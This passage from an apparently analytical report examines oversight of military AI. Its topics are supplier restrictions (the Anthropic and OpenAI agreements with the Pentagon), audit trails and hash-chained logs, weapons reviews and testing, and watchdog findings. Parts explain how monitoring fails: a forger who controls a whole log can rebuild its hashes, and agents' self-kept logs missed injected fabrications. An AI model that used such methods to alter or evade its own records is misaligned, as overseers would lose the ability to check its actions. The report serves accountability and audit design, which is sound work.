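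How well this works depends on how many people can review what the filter flags. Suppose users send a million prompts a day and 100 of them break a restriction. A filter that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would produce 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them would take 91 hours a day, or about 12 full-time people with security clearances. An AI company could afford 12 people, but judging the alerts would be harder, because reviewers would often need to know why the user wanted the answer, and the prompt may not reveal that.

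A supplier has the most control when it hosts the model itself, because it can cut off a customer who breaks the terms. OpenAI agreed to provide its models only through the cloud and not on "edge devices" such as computers aboard drones. The company argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, since they would need a model on board. The argument is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its radio, but less so for a weapon that receives coordinates over a data link from a model selecting targets on a distant server. Cloud hosting also does not stop a model from writing target lists.

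The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the case against Anthropic. Michael warned in his memo about a supplier that could change its software's behaviour during a war. OpenAI's agreement gives it "full discretion" over the safety software around its models, including updates, so the Pentagon seems to have let OpenAI keep more continuing control than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI, or it may not have expected OpenAI to use that control.

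Cleared staff can supply some of the context that filters lack, for example by asking an analyst what a search was for. OpenAI's agreement includes cleared engineers who work with the government and cleared safety researchers "in the loop". But OpenAI does not specify whether they can read every prompt or only the cases that officials bring to them. Secrecy rules may also prevent an engineer who sees a violation from describing it to managers without clearances, even if those managers decide whether to end the contract.

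### Whether the government or the supplier should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The principle behind his complaint is that voters can remove a president but not an AI company's board. The majority in Washington likewise held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". A military that uses models from four companies, each with its own forbidden uses, would also have trouble planning. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

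Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting is the best evidence for that worry. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea, because no officer should have to call a supplier while a missile is on its way.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that the restrictions excluded two broad categories of use, which everyone knew in advance. A commander can plan around them as they would around an aircraft's weight limit. Lin found no evidence that the company had asked for any other role in operations, and Amodei wrote that it had never objected to a particular operation. The appeal to democracy is also weaker on surveillance than on weapons, because executive branch officials were deciding and Congress had not settled whether the military may use AI to analyse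 purchased data on millions of Americans.

The case for the supplier starts from a company's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells. Even Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business. The maker also tends to know best how its product fails, which is a reason to take its warnings about weapons seriously. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In March, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), it promised to keep providing its models at nominal cost during the move.

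Declining a sale is easier to defend than restricting a product the customer already depends on. The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude, even with three rivals available, and it was fighting a war in Iran for part of that time. If every company able to build such models adopted the same restriction, they would have set national policy without a vote. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "mass" surveillance or a "fully autonomous" weapon in unclear cases, and a supplier that insists on its own reading would gain some of the power that Hegseth feared.

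The Pentagon and Anthropic both accept that the Pentagon may replace a supplier and that a supplier may withdraw. They disagree about the months before the handover is complete, when the military still relies on the model, and about how far the government may go beyond ending the contract. A contract could address the first issue by fixing the length of the handover and naming a neutral arbitrator with a security clearance to settle disputes over wording. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to consider the second.

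### Whether anyone could have checked the terms

Neither Anthropic's restrictions nor the Pentagon's clause would have let the supplier check how the military used Claude.

The restriction on weapons had a fairly clear standard, since Amodei defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that chooses and attacks its targets with no human in the loop at all. The military would have complied even if an officer spent only a few seconds approving each target on a list Claude drew up. Public statements of the surveillance restriction gave no such threshold, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could have disagreed about whether a search of 5,000 people was "mass" surveillance.

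The larger gap was that Anthropic could not see the prompts or the risk scores, which were on the Pentagon's side. If it had learned of a breach, it could have withheld its next model but not switched off the current one. The company won in California partly by proving that it had no way to interfere with Claude on military systems. The same evidence shows that it could not have enforced its own restrictions on those systems.

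A supplier is even less able to check compliance under an "all lawful uses" clause, because the department's own lawyers would normally decide whether a use was lawful. Supporters of the clause could reasonably say that checking the military is a job for inspectors general, courts and Congress rather than a software company. Those bodies have better legal powers, but they would still need evidence of what users asked the model to do.

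OpenAI is in a better position to gather evidence, if its filters and staff have the access it describes. But its independence is doubtful, because the customer it would be checking is also paying it, and the only remedy it names for a breach is termination. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A supplier that had seen this would have a strong reason to raise a violation quietly, or not at all. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether OpenAI's silence meant that the Pentagon was complying with the terms.

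An independent auditor could avoid much of this. Claude Gov already gave each prompt a risk score, so an auditor with the right clearance could have read the 200 highest-scoring prompts each quarter, along with a random sample of the rest. The auditor would tell both parties only how many prompts broke the agreed rule. The supplier would learn whether the military was keeping its promise without seeing any secrets or gaining a say in operations. The parties would have to replace "mass" with something countable, such as any search covering more than 1,000 Americans without a written legal basis for each. The Pentagon would also have to keep the prompts, unaltered, until the auditor had read them.

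## Records that allow an audit after the event

An auditor who arrives months after a strike can examine only what the force recorded at the time and kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its life. For a single strike, auditability depends mostly on an audit trail, a time-ordered record from which a reviewer can reconstruct what the system and its operators did.

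Auditability is different from explainability. A system is explainable if somebody can give the reasons for its output in terms a person understands. Suppose targeting software rated a building 91% likely to be a command post, and one officer approved the strike although the rules required two approvers. A reviewer with good records can find this breach without knowing how the software arrived at 91%. Conversely, a contact mine is easy to explain, because it explodes when a ship touches it, but it leaves no record of what set it off.

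The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) concedes that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, but requires the ministry to be able to audit "either the systems or their outputs". The audit has to satisfy the people formally responsible for the system, so the ministry's own officials decide how much auditing is enough.

### What an investigator would need

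A log is useful only if it can settle a particular question. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adapts a method from financial auditing. Before anyone looks at the evidence, a claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A person approves every strike" specifies none of these. A more specific claim could be that in March an authorised officer approved every target in one province before weapon release, under version 3 of the targeting order. The force making this claim would still have to specify the records, who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

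Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim. The claim is contradicted if there is one proven exception, and supported only if the evidence covers every strike, including any that the force failed to log. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor reports which record was missing.

To investigate one AI-assisted strike, a reviewer would need roughly the following.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
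| Model version and settings | Whether the force used the software that testers had approved |
| Sensor data and intelligence files | What information the system had, and how old it was |
| Output and confidence | What the software proposed, and how strongly |
| The operator's screen | Which images, scores and warnings the officer could see |
| Each action, with its time and author | Who opened, approved, refused or changed what, and in what order |
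| Rules of engagement in force | What the officer was allowed to do at that moment |
| Result | What the weapon hit, and whom it harmed |

It is easy to forget to save what users saw on the screen, because the software generates it afresh each time. In the case of the school at Minab, unnamed sources say the targeting platform warned users to re-verify old intelligence. A saved copy of the screen would show whether the warning appeared for that target and how prominent it was. The dates on the intelligence file would show how long the target's label had been out of date.

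### What the policies ask for

American and British policies deal mainly with how developers build a system, and much less with recording what happens when a force uses it. The Pentagon adopted its AI ethical principles in February 2020, according to GAO. The "traceable" principle requires relevant staff to understand the technology, with the help of auditable methods, data sources and design documentation. These materials would help an investigator learn how engineers built the model, but the principle does not mention recording the operator's screen, the time of an approval or the result of a strike.

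The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires staff to record where data came from, "from the point of collection to ingestion by the AI", and to control changes to any data that affects the output. These rules appear in a passage on data for machine learning, so they mainly concern training data, though a strict reader could also apply them to live sensor feeds. Each major defence organisation must also give the ministry a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by "auditable evidence".

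The British directive JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's performance "at an appropriate rate" once it is in use. It also recommends that an expert check the output when it supports important or risky decisions. But it does not require a log of each output and each human response. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the monitoring rule has not yet led to concrete contract terms. Other British policies may require strike records, but JSP 936 does not link those records to the model's version or output.

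The US rules for buying software have a similar gap. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting program through the Pentagon's software acquisition process and finds no fixed mechanism for verifying, before the execution phase, that meaningful human oversight is technically possible. A program could therefore reach that phase before anyone had confirmed that its software could record an override. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's June draft would have created a repository for failures and near misses, in addition to its rule on keeping targeting records.

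Civilian rules are only slightly more developed. Zhao points out that Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which does not cover military systems, will require high-risk AI to log events automatically but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A draft internet standard for AI agents lists minimum log fields, including the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A targeting log with the same omission would show that a strike was approved but not its coordinates.

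### Making changes visible

Even a full log is weak evidence if the unit under investigation could have edited it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a cryptographic hash function, even though they can't prevent every edit. The function turns a record of any length into a short number, called its hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can in practice find a second record with the same hash.

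To protect the order of entries as well as their contents, the software calculates each entry's hash from both the new record and the previous hash:

h_i = H(record_i, h_(i-1))

Here H is the hash function and h_i is the hash of entry i. Changing an early entry therefore changes every hash after it.

A toy function simple enough for a pocket calculator shows how this works. Each record is a number made of the time and the vehicle, so 13:55 and vehicle 17 become 135517. The function adds the previous hash (0 for the first entry), multiplies by 321, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder as the new hash. For the second entry below, (135812 + 850) × 321 = 43,868,502, which leaves a remainder of 502.

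| Entry | Record | As a number | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:55, software proposes vehicle 17 | 135517 | 850 |
| 2 | 13:58, officer approves vehicle 12 | 135812 | 502 |
| 3 | 14:02, missile hits vehicle 17 | 140217 | 717 |

The log shows a breach because the officer approved one vehicle and the missile hit another. If someone later changes the second entry to "approves vehicle 17", a reviewer's findings will depend on how thorough the forger was.

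| What the forger changes | Stored hashes | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 2 only | 850, 502, 717 | Entry 2 now gives 113, which does not match 502 |
| Entry 2 and its hash | 850, 113, 717 | Entry 3 now gives 473, which does not match 717 |
| Entry 2 and every hash from there on | 850, 113, 473 | Everything matches |

A forger who controls the whole log can rebuild it so that it passes every internal check. An outside party can expose the forgery if it receives the latest hash as soon as the software calculates it. For example, if a parliamentary audit office has held the hash 717 since 14:03, a log whose final hash is 473 is a forgery.

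Real systems use much larger hashes. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, uses SHA-256, whose hashes have 256 binary digits. It also numbers its entries, so a check can distinguish a missing entry from an altered one. The latest hash goes to storage that the operator cannot overwrite, or to a public log. Both *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) and *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) propose a blockchain for this purpose, though the latter notes that a trusted timestamping service may also work. An armed force would probably prefer to keep the hashes in an inspector's safe, since a burst of public hashes could reveal that an operation had begun.

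The outside party learns almost nothing from the hash. It could guess the contents of a short, predictable record and test each guess against the hash, but the force can prevent this by adding a secret random number to every record. States could therefore exchange hashes without exchanging the records.

Lodging hashes more often also gives staff less time to rewrite the log. If the force lodges a hash once a day at midnight, staff who make a mistake at noon have 12 hours to rewrite it, compared with less than a minute if the force lodges one every minute.

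### Logs on drones and missiles

A drone may have too little bandwidth to send its full record home. Thirty minutes of video at 5 megabits a second comes to about 1.1 gigabytes, which would take more than ten days to send over a slow radio link of 10 kilobits a second. The same link can carry a SHA-256 hash of the video in a fraction of a second. The drone can therefore send the hash during the flight, and a reviewer can check the video against it after landing.

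A hash of the video is not enough for a munition that destroys itself, because nobody can recover the video from its hash. Investigators usually find an airliner's flight recorder, but a loitering munition's memory is next to the warhead and would probably be destroyed. The munition would have to send a small summary before impact, such as the coordinates, the target class, the confidence score and one compressed picture. At 10 kilobits a second, a 50-kilobyte picture takes 40 seconds to send, so the designers would have to decide how early in the dive to take it.

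An enemy may also capture the machine. The cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey developed a method for this problem in the 1990s. The machine protects each entry with a secret key, replaces that key with its own hash, and erases the old one. Captors get only the current key, which doesn't let them read earlier entries or change them undetected. They could still forge later entries, so headquarters has to record when it lost the machine.

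### Keeping the log, finding it and opening it

A Dutch case that did not involve AI shows how evidence can survive and still be useless for ten years. On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and killed at least 70 civilians. The next morning another Dutch F-16 filmed the damage. An official inquiry complained in a letter to the minister that it had asked for the footage repeatedly over a year and a half (Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025)). The ministry had replied that the footage had seemed irrelevant and that newer recordings had overwritten it.

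On 26 March 2025, two months after the inquiry reported, officials found the footage while searching for documents for a lawsuit. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025), shows that it had been in a mission archive at Leeuwarden since 2017. The minister had personally asked about it in February and received the same wrong answer. Just Security described the video as far from insignificant.

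A second commission found no sign that anyone had hidden the footage on purpose. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), the commission blamed misunderstandings, staff changes, confused terminology and the passage of time. The inquiry had received a compilation that contained parts of the footage, but nobody recognised them. A hash chain would not have solved any of these problems, but an index linking every recording to a strike might have, as might a rule that a search is incomplete until someone has checked each archive on a list.

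The dates also show the risk of deleting records too early. The government set up the inquiry in 2020, five years after the strike, so a rule to delete recordings after three years would have left the inquiry without any footage. JSP 936 sets no retention period and refers staff to existing software policy. A force could reasonably delete most sensor data within months if it kept everything connected with a weapon release for much longer.

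*aiAuthZ* deletes the contents of old entries in a hash chain but keeps their hashes, so the chain still passes its checks and each decision remains on record. This suits a company that has to delete personal data. If strike records were handled this way, an investigator could prove that an officer approved a target but could not see the picture the officer was looking at.

Classification also restricts who can read a log. A strike log combines intelligence, weapon performance and rules of engagement, so it would normally be at least as secret as the most secret item in it. JSP 936 warns that combining data can raise the classification further. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the owner disclose one event at a time. A military version could give a parliamentary auditor managed access like that given to treaty inspectors, and the auditor could use the hashes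 to check that nobody had altered the disclosed records.

The Dutch Ministry of Defence agreed to show one video of the attack with its operational data removed, but withheld a wider shot because it revealed too much about how F-16s operate. The inquiry wanted the body investigating the lost footage to question soldiers under oath. The country's safety board has that power, but the law bars it from investigating wartime events. A country that wants usable records should decide in advance who may open them, because otherwise the organisation under investigation will have a large say.

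Commercial AI makes access harder still, because the supplier may hold part of the record. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call this "audit asymmetry". If a supplier's filter blocks or changes an answer, the military may be unable to reconstruct why. Wei and Shu propose a state-controlled log of the model's version, the prompts, any rules triggered, human interventions and the outcome. This would solve the military's problem, but the state would hold all the evidence and the supplier couldn't check whether its restrictions were followed. Giving the supplier a copy of each hash would at least stop either side from rewriting the record unnoticed.

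### What a log cannot show

A log can prove that someone's account was used to press a button, but not that anyone deliberated. Zhao describes an imaginary office agent that emails a document to the press after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. The company's policy requires a separate authorisation that names the recipient and the exact file. The authorisation server has no such record, so the email breaks the policy despite the click. By the same logic, a targeting system should not keep the only record of its own approvals. A separate system could issue an authorisation for one target and one time window, which the weapon would need before release. That would be much better evidence of who approved what, but it would not show what the officer understood.

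Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that a log written only by the people under audit can never show that they followed a rule every time. For example, a unit that carries out 40 approved strikes in March would leave the same log, with valid hashes, if it also carried out one unapproved strike and did not log it. No honest method of reading the log can tell the two cases apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* lists completeness as something it does not try to guarantee.

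In an experiment cited by Zhao, Dai and colleagues tested the logs that AI agents' software keeps about itself by introducing 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the software's own log detected none of them, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28.

Auditors can check a strike log against the number of munitions missing from stock, provided that another unit keeps the count. The comparison can reveal strikes left out of the log, as well as invented strikes for which no munitions are missing. Intelligence work is harder to check this way because searching location records doesn't use munitions. An independent record of those searches would have to come from the network, for example from a gateway that every request to the model must pass through and that the analysts do not control.

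Records also get lost, especially in war. If a strike's approval record is missing, Zhao would call the strike undecidable and report the loss as a separate finding. This is fair to an officer whose server was destroyed in a fire, but it could also reward a unit for losing its records. A policy can remove much of that incentive by treating a failure to keep a record as a breach in itself, unless the unit reported the loss immediately.

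Even perfect records may not show why a neural network produced a particular output. The network multiplies and adds millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything to a person on their own. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes in JSP 936 that explaining an individual decision can be "difficult or impossible", and relies instead on testing how well the system performs overall. A chatbot can give a reason for its answer when asked, but that reason is also generated output and may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

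If the force kept the exact version of the model and its inputs, investigators can still learn a good deal by running it again and changing one input at a time. They could replace an outdated "military facility" label with "school" and see whether the building drops off the target list. If it does, the label was decisive. If it stays near the top, something else in the data drove the recommendation, and other schools may be at risk. The method is less exact for chatbots, which usually choose their words partly at random, so investigators would have to run the model many times with each label and compare how often the building appears.

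## Reviews, testing and watchdogs inside governments

Most checks on military AI take place before any strike, when officials decide whether to build a weapon and then whether to field it. Nearly everyone who does these checks works for the government seeking the weapon.

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that circles over a valley, searches for mobile rocket launchers with its camera and attacks any it finds without a person approving each attack.

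### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, but its Department of Defense has required its own legal reviews since the 1970s. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires one whenever the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

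Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether a force can direct it at military targets. They would need test results for the munition, because a lawyer cannot tell from the plans how often it mistakes a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher. An error rate of one lorry in 50 may never matter over an empty valley, but it would produce about ten false targets over a motorway carrying 500 lorries. The lawyers could approve the munition only for areas without civilian traffic, and an auditor could later compare that condition with the flight records.

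Article 36 does little to help an outside verifier, because it does not require a state to publish its reviews or show them to anyone, and it creates no body to check them. Reviewers consider how a force is expected to use the weapon, so they may never consider an officer using it in other ways. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a "means or method of warfare" and so needs a review.

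### The senior review

The munition chooses its own targets and is meant for attack, so it also needs the Pentagon's senior review. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes this as a secondary review, in addition to the standard weapons review. Three officials must approve the munition before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
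|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and doctrine allow for it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
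| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |
| Later changes | No separate requirement | Somebody is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |

For smaller programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review, so engineers may have settled much of the design before anyone senior looks at it. The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so using the munition in war would count as fielding even if the Army called it an experiment.

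The Army could avoid the review by changing the design. If an operator had to pick each launcher on a screen, the munition would be semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. It would lose the exemption if its software also had a mode intended for autonomous attacks, even one that crews normally left off. An inspector could check for such a mode by examining the software, which is easier than finding out how crews behave. Besides certain defensive weapons, the directive also exempts autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which could cover some jammers.

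The directive calls for acquisition rules that make officials document each decision that a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. These documents deserve more attention than they get, because a weapon wrongly classified as exempt needs neither a review nor a waiver and so would not appear in the waiver notices that Congress receives. An auditor with access to the exemption files could pick ten weapons and check whether each one fits its category.

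Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review for "urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define. The waiver covers only that review, so requirements elsewhere in the directive to test the weapon and review its legality still apply unless Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board waives them.

The public cannot tell how often officials use this procedure. In a statement quoted by Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said that no weapon had needed the senior review. Breaking Defense noted that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous enough and potentially lethal, or officials had waived the review for those that were. By early 2023 the Pentagon's statements had become more ambiguous. In June 2026, DefenseScoop found the department still "largely unforthcoming" about which weapons go through the review.

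### Testing a system that learned from data

Armed forces test a new weapon in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, often against people playing the enemy. The results for a conventional shell stay useful for years, because later shells should fly much like the ones tested.

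Results for the munition would go out of date faster. Its engineers trained a neural network to recognise launchers from thousands of labelled pictures, rather than writing rules for what a launcher looks like, so its accuracy depends on how closely the battlefield resembles those pictures. If most of them came from a desert in summer, the munition might fail in snow even though nobody had changed its software.

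Updates cause a different problem. A programmer who changes ordinary software can often tell from the altered lines which functions to test again. Retraining a neural network changes many of its internal numbers at once, so improving its performance on one kind of object can worsen it on another. Suppose the Army tests two versions of the munition's software on 1,000 pictures.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
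|---|---|---|
| Launchers recognised, out of 900 | 846 | 882 |
| Civilian lorries recognised as harmless, out of 100 | 98 | 90 |
| Correct overall | 94.4% | 97.2% |

Version 2 scores better overall than version 1, but it mistakes lorries for launchers five times as often, so above the motorway it would produce about 50 false targets instead of ten. The lawyers who approved version 1 would be relying on an error rate that no longer applied.

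Showing that errors are rare also takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that the munition attacks the wrong thing less than once in 1,000 engagements, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a single mistake. No army will fire 3,000 munitions in testing, so most of the trials have to be simulations, and their results are reliable only if the simulated lorries closely resemble real ones. After a substantial update, testers have to repeat many of the trials.

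The directive partly addresses this. After initial operational testing, any change to a weapon must undergo appropriate testing to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Testers must also examine each new "operating state" of the system, such as searching or attacking. But retraining can alter what the munition attacks without adding a new state, so testers who looked only for new states would miss version 2's problem. Tests under the general rule about changes would still reveal it, but only if someone decided that "appropriate" testing should include pictures of lorries.

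Under these rules, testers must show before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick corrections are useful in a war, but each one also needs testing. A force that updates its software every week has to test every week or use a version that nobody has fully tested.

A modified weapon goes back to the senior officials only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what they approved. A developer could make 20 small updates, none of them substantial, and end up with a very different weapon. Reviewers could prevent this by comparing each new version with the one the officials approved rather than with the previous update.

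The enemy will also change its behaviour. The directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries", but a test team can try only the tricks it thinks of. An enemy that recovers an unexploded munition may be able to try disguises on it until one works, and might then paint launchers to look like milk lorries. The Army would then retrain the software, perhaps so that it flags more lorries as possible launchers.

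### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that the armed services would not be the only judges of their own weapons. Its director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. Under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic testing and for collecting data once a weapon is in use, and it can order extra tests after updates. It approves the operational test plans of major programmes and of others that it oversees. A cheap drone may fall into neither group, in which case the service that wants it runs the tests with less outside scrutiny.

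In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. He argued that some of its work was redundant, which may have been true for older weapons that several organisations were already testing. But AI adds work because every significant update can require another evaluation, and a smaller office will have to choose which updates to examine.

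### What the Government Accountability Office found

An October 2026 GAO report is the best public evidence on how the Pentagon follows its own AI guidance. It examined "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Deputy Secretary of Defense set out six tenets for this approach in a May 2021 memo. According to NPR, they stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort.

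GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, and the special operations and cyber commands. Each answered questions about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) has the fullest public account of the answers.

| What GAO asked about | Answers from the 10 components |
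|---|---|
| Any step towards the tenet on governance | All 10 had taken one |
| An oversight body | 9 had set one up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Project requirements that match the tenets | 4 said there were none |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 said yes, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |

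The components did better at creating committees than on the projects themselves. GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some projects were in early stages, so their managers may not yet have planned the monitoring. The four that had identified no risks might have harmless projects, or they might not have looked. For a weapon that needs the senior review, "don't know" would not be an acceptable answer by the time of fielding, because the reviewing officials must verify that monitoring is in place.

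GAO warned that the 10 cases cannot show how common these problems are across the department. Officials thought the department's real number of AI uses was probably higher than the 378 they had counted. Even if GAO had picked the 10 projects at random, four out of 10 would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth told the department to speed up in his January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show how the strategy has affected oversight.

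The findings about the central office do not depend on a sample. The Pentagon authorised 10 posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026. That left one person for every 126 of the Pentagon's 378 known uses of AI. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026, four years after the plan began, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished, according to the department's records.

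Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Four components told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from others' practices while it built its own governance structure, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The Air Force also reported that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' proprietary models.

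GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both by email but had done neither by 22 October, and GAO had no completion date for them. GAO can publish its findings and check later on progress, but it cannot order a department to hire anyone.

Two years earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, had found related problems in the office that leads the Defense Department's AI work. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s ...* (2024) found that the office's charter, due in June 2022, was still a draft in June 2024. Officials said the missing policy had caused confusion about the office's responsibilities. The inspector general had also planned to examine how the office bought and developed AI products, but narrowed the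 evaluation to strategy and policy after finding these gaps.

That evaluation prompted the office to produce an overdue implementation plan, and the inspector general closed the related recommendation. By 2026, GAO could cite a finished charter. Watchdogs seem able to get missing documents written, although it can take years.

### Britain and Sweden

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre carry out the reviews required by Article 36. The ministry has published a description of the process but does not publish the reviews. In addition, its AI directive, JSP 936, requires each major defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for AI.

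JSP 936 covers much more than Directive 3000.09, because it also applies to AI that is not part of a weapon. British software that generates target lists would need risk assessment, testing and monitoring, whereas equivalent American software falls outside the directive. The American procedure is more specific about autonomous weapons, because it names the officials who must approve them and requires approval at two fixed points. An investigator can therefore ask to see particular signatures. Both systems rely on officials inside each country's own defence ministry.

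Sweden has tried to make its legal review less dependent on the people who want the weapon. Since the 1970s it has used a government-appointed delegation that includes lawyers, doctors, military officers and weapons engineers. This mix allows a doctor to challenge an engineer's claims about injuries, or an engineer to explain to the lawyers why a test result might not hold in winter. If the delegation objects to a weapon, it can press the armed forces to change its design or restrict its use. The armed forces can appeal to the government, so elected ministers make the final decision.

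### Whether delay costs more than errors

Hegseth has argued that the checks are dangerous because they cause delay. In a January 2026 speech reported by NPR, he called the Pentagon's months and years of committee cycles "unacceptable" and said the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

In some cases he is probably right. Suppose ten enemy drones a month attack a base that has no defence against them. The Army can install an immature gun today that stops 60% of them, or wait six months for a version that stops 80%. Over a year, 48 drones get through if the Army installs the immature gun. If it waits, 72 get through, 60 in the first six months and 12 in the next six. An imperfect weapon is therefore better than none if its only fault is that it misses some of its targets.

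If the immature gun sometimes fires at friendly helicopters, commanders may switch it off whenever aircraft are near. A gun that is off half the time would stop only 30% of the drones, and 84 would get through over the year, which is worse than waiting. The Army would learn from testing whether its gun had this fault.

According to GAO, the Pentagon similarly argued in its 2022 plan that Responsible AI builds trust and so overcomes the hesitancy that slows adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that Responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". He also argued that good testing teaches operators what a system can and cannot do. This argument holds only if the testing is real. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment trusted an adviser more when researchers merely described it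 as extensively tested.

Haste can also damage relations with allies. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the 90-day update of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump had ordered. Gallego (2026) warned that a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident could lead an ally to restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a poorly tested weapon. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to civilian harm.

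The Pentagon is speeding up its procedures. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, described a November memo meant to reform the lengthy approval process for anti-drone weapons. Directive 3000.09 already exempts many of these weapons from the senior review, so that review is probably not what slows their approval.

A larger change is the planned Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to address an acquisition system that was not keeping up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. The command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that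 its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable unmanned forces.

Directive 3000.09 makes the heads of the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for testing their weapons, arranging legal reviews and submitting weapons to the senior officials. It does not mention the new command for autonomous warfare, which did not exist in 2023. If the command buys its own weapons, the Pentagon will have to assign these duties to it or to someone else.

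Congress could settle this, because a new unified command needs legislation. The project's leaders planned to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December. They add in their memo that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if no law passes. Legislators could make their approval conditional on an independent test team for the command's weapons, but the Pentagon's fallback gives them less leverage.

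### What legislatures and courts can see

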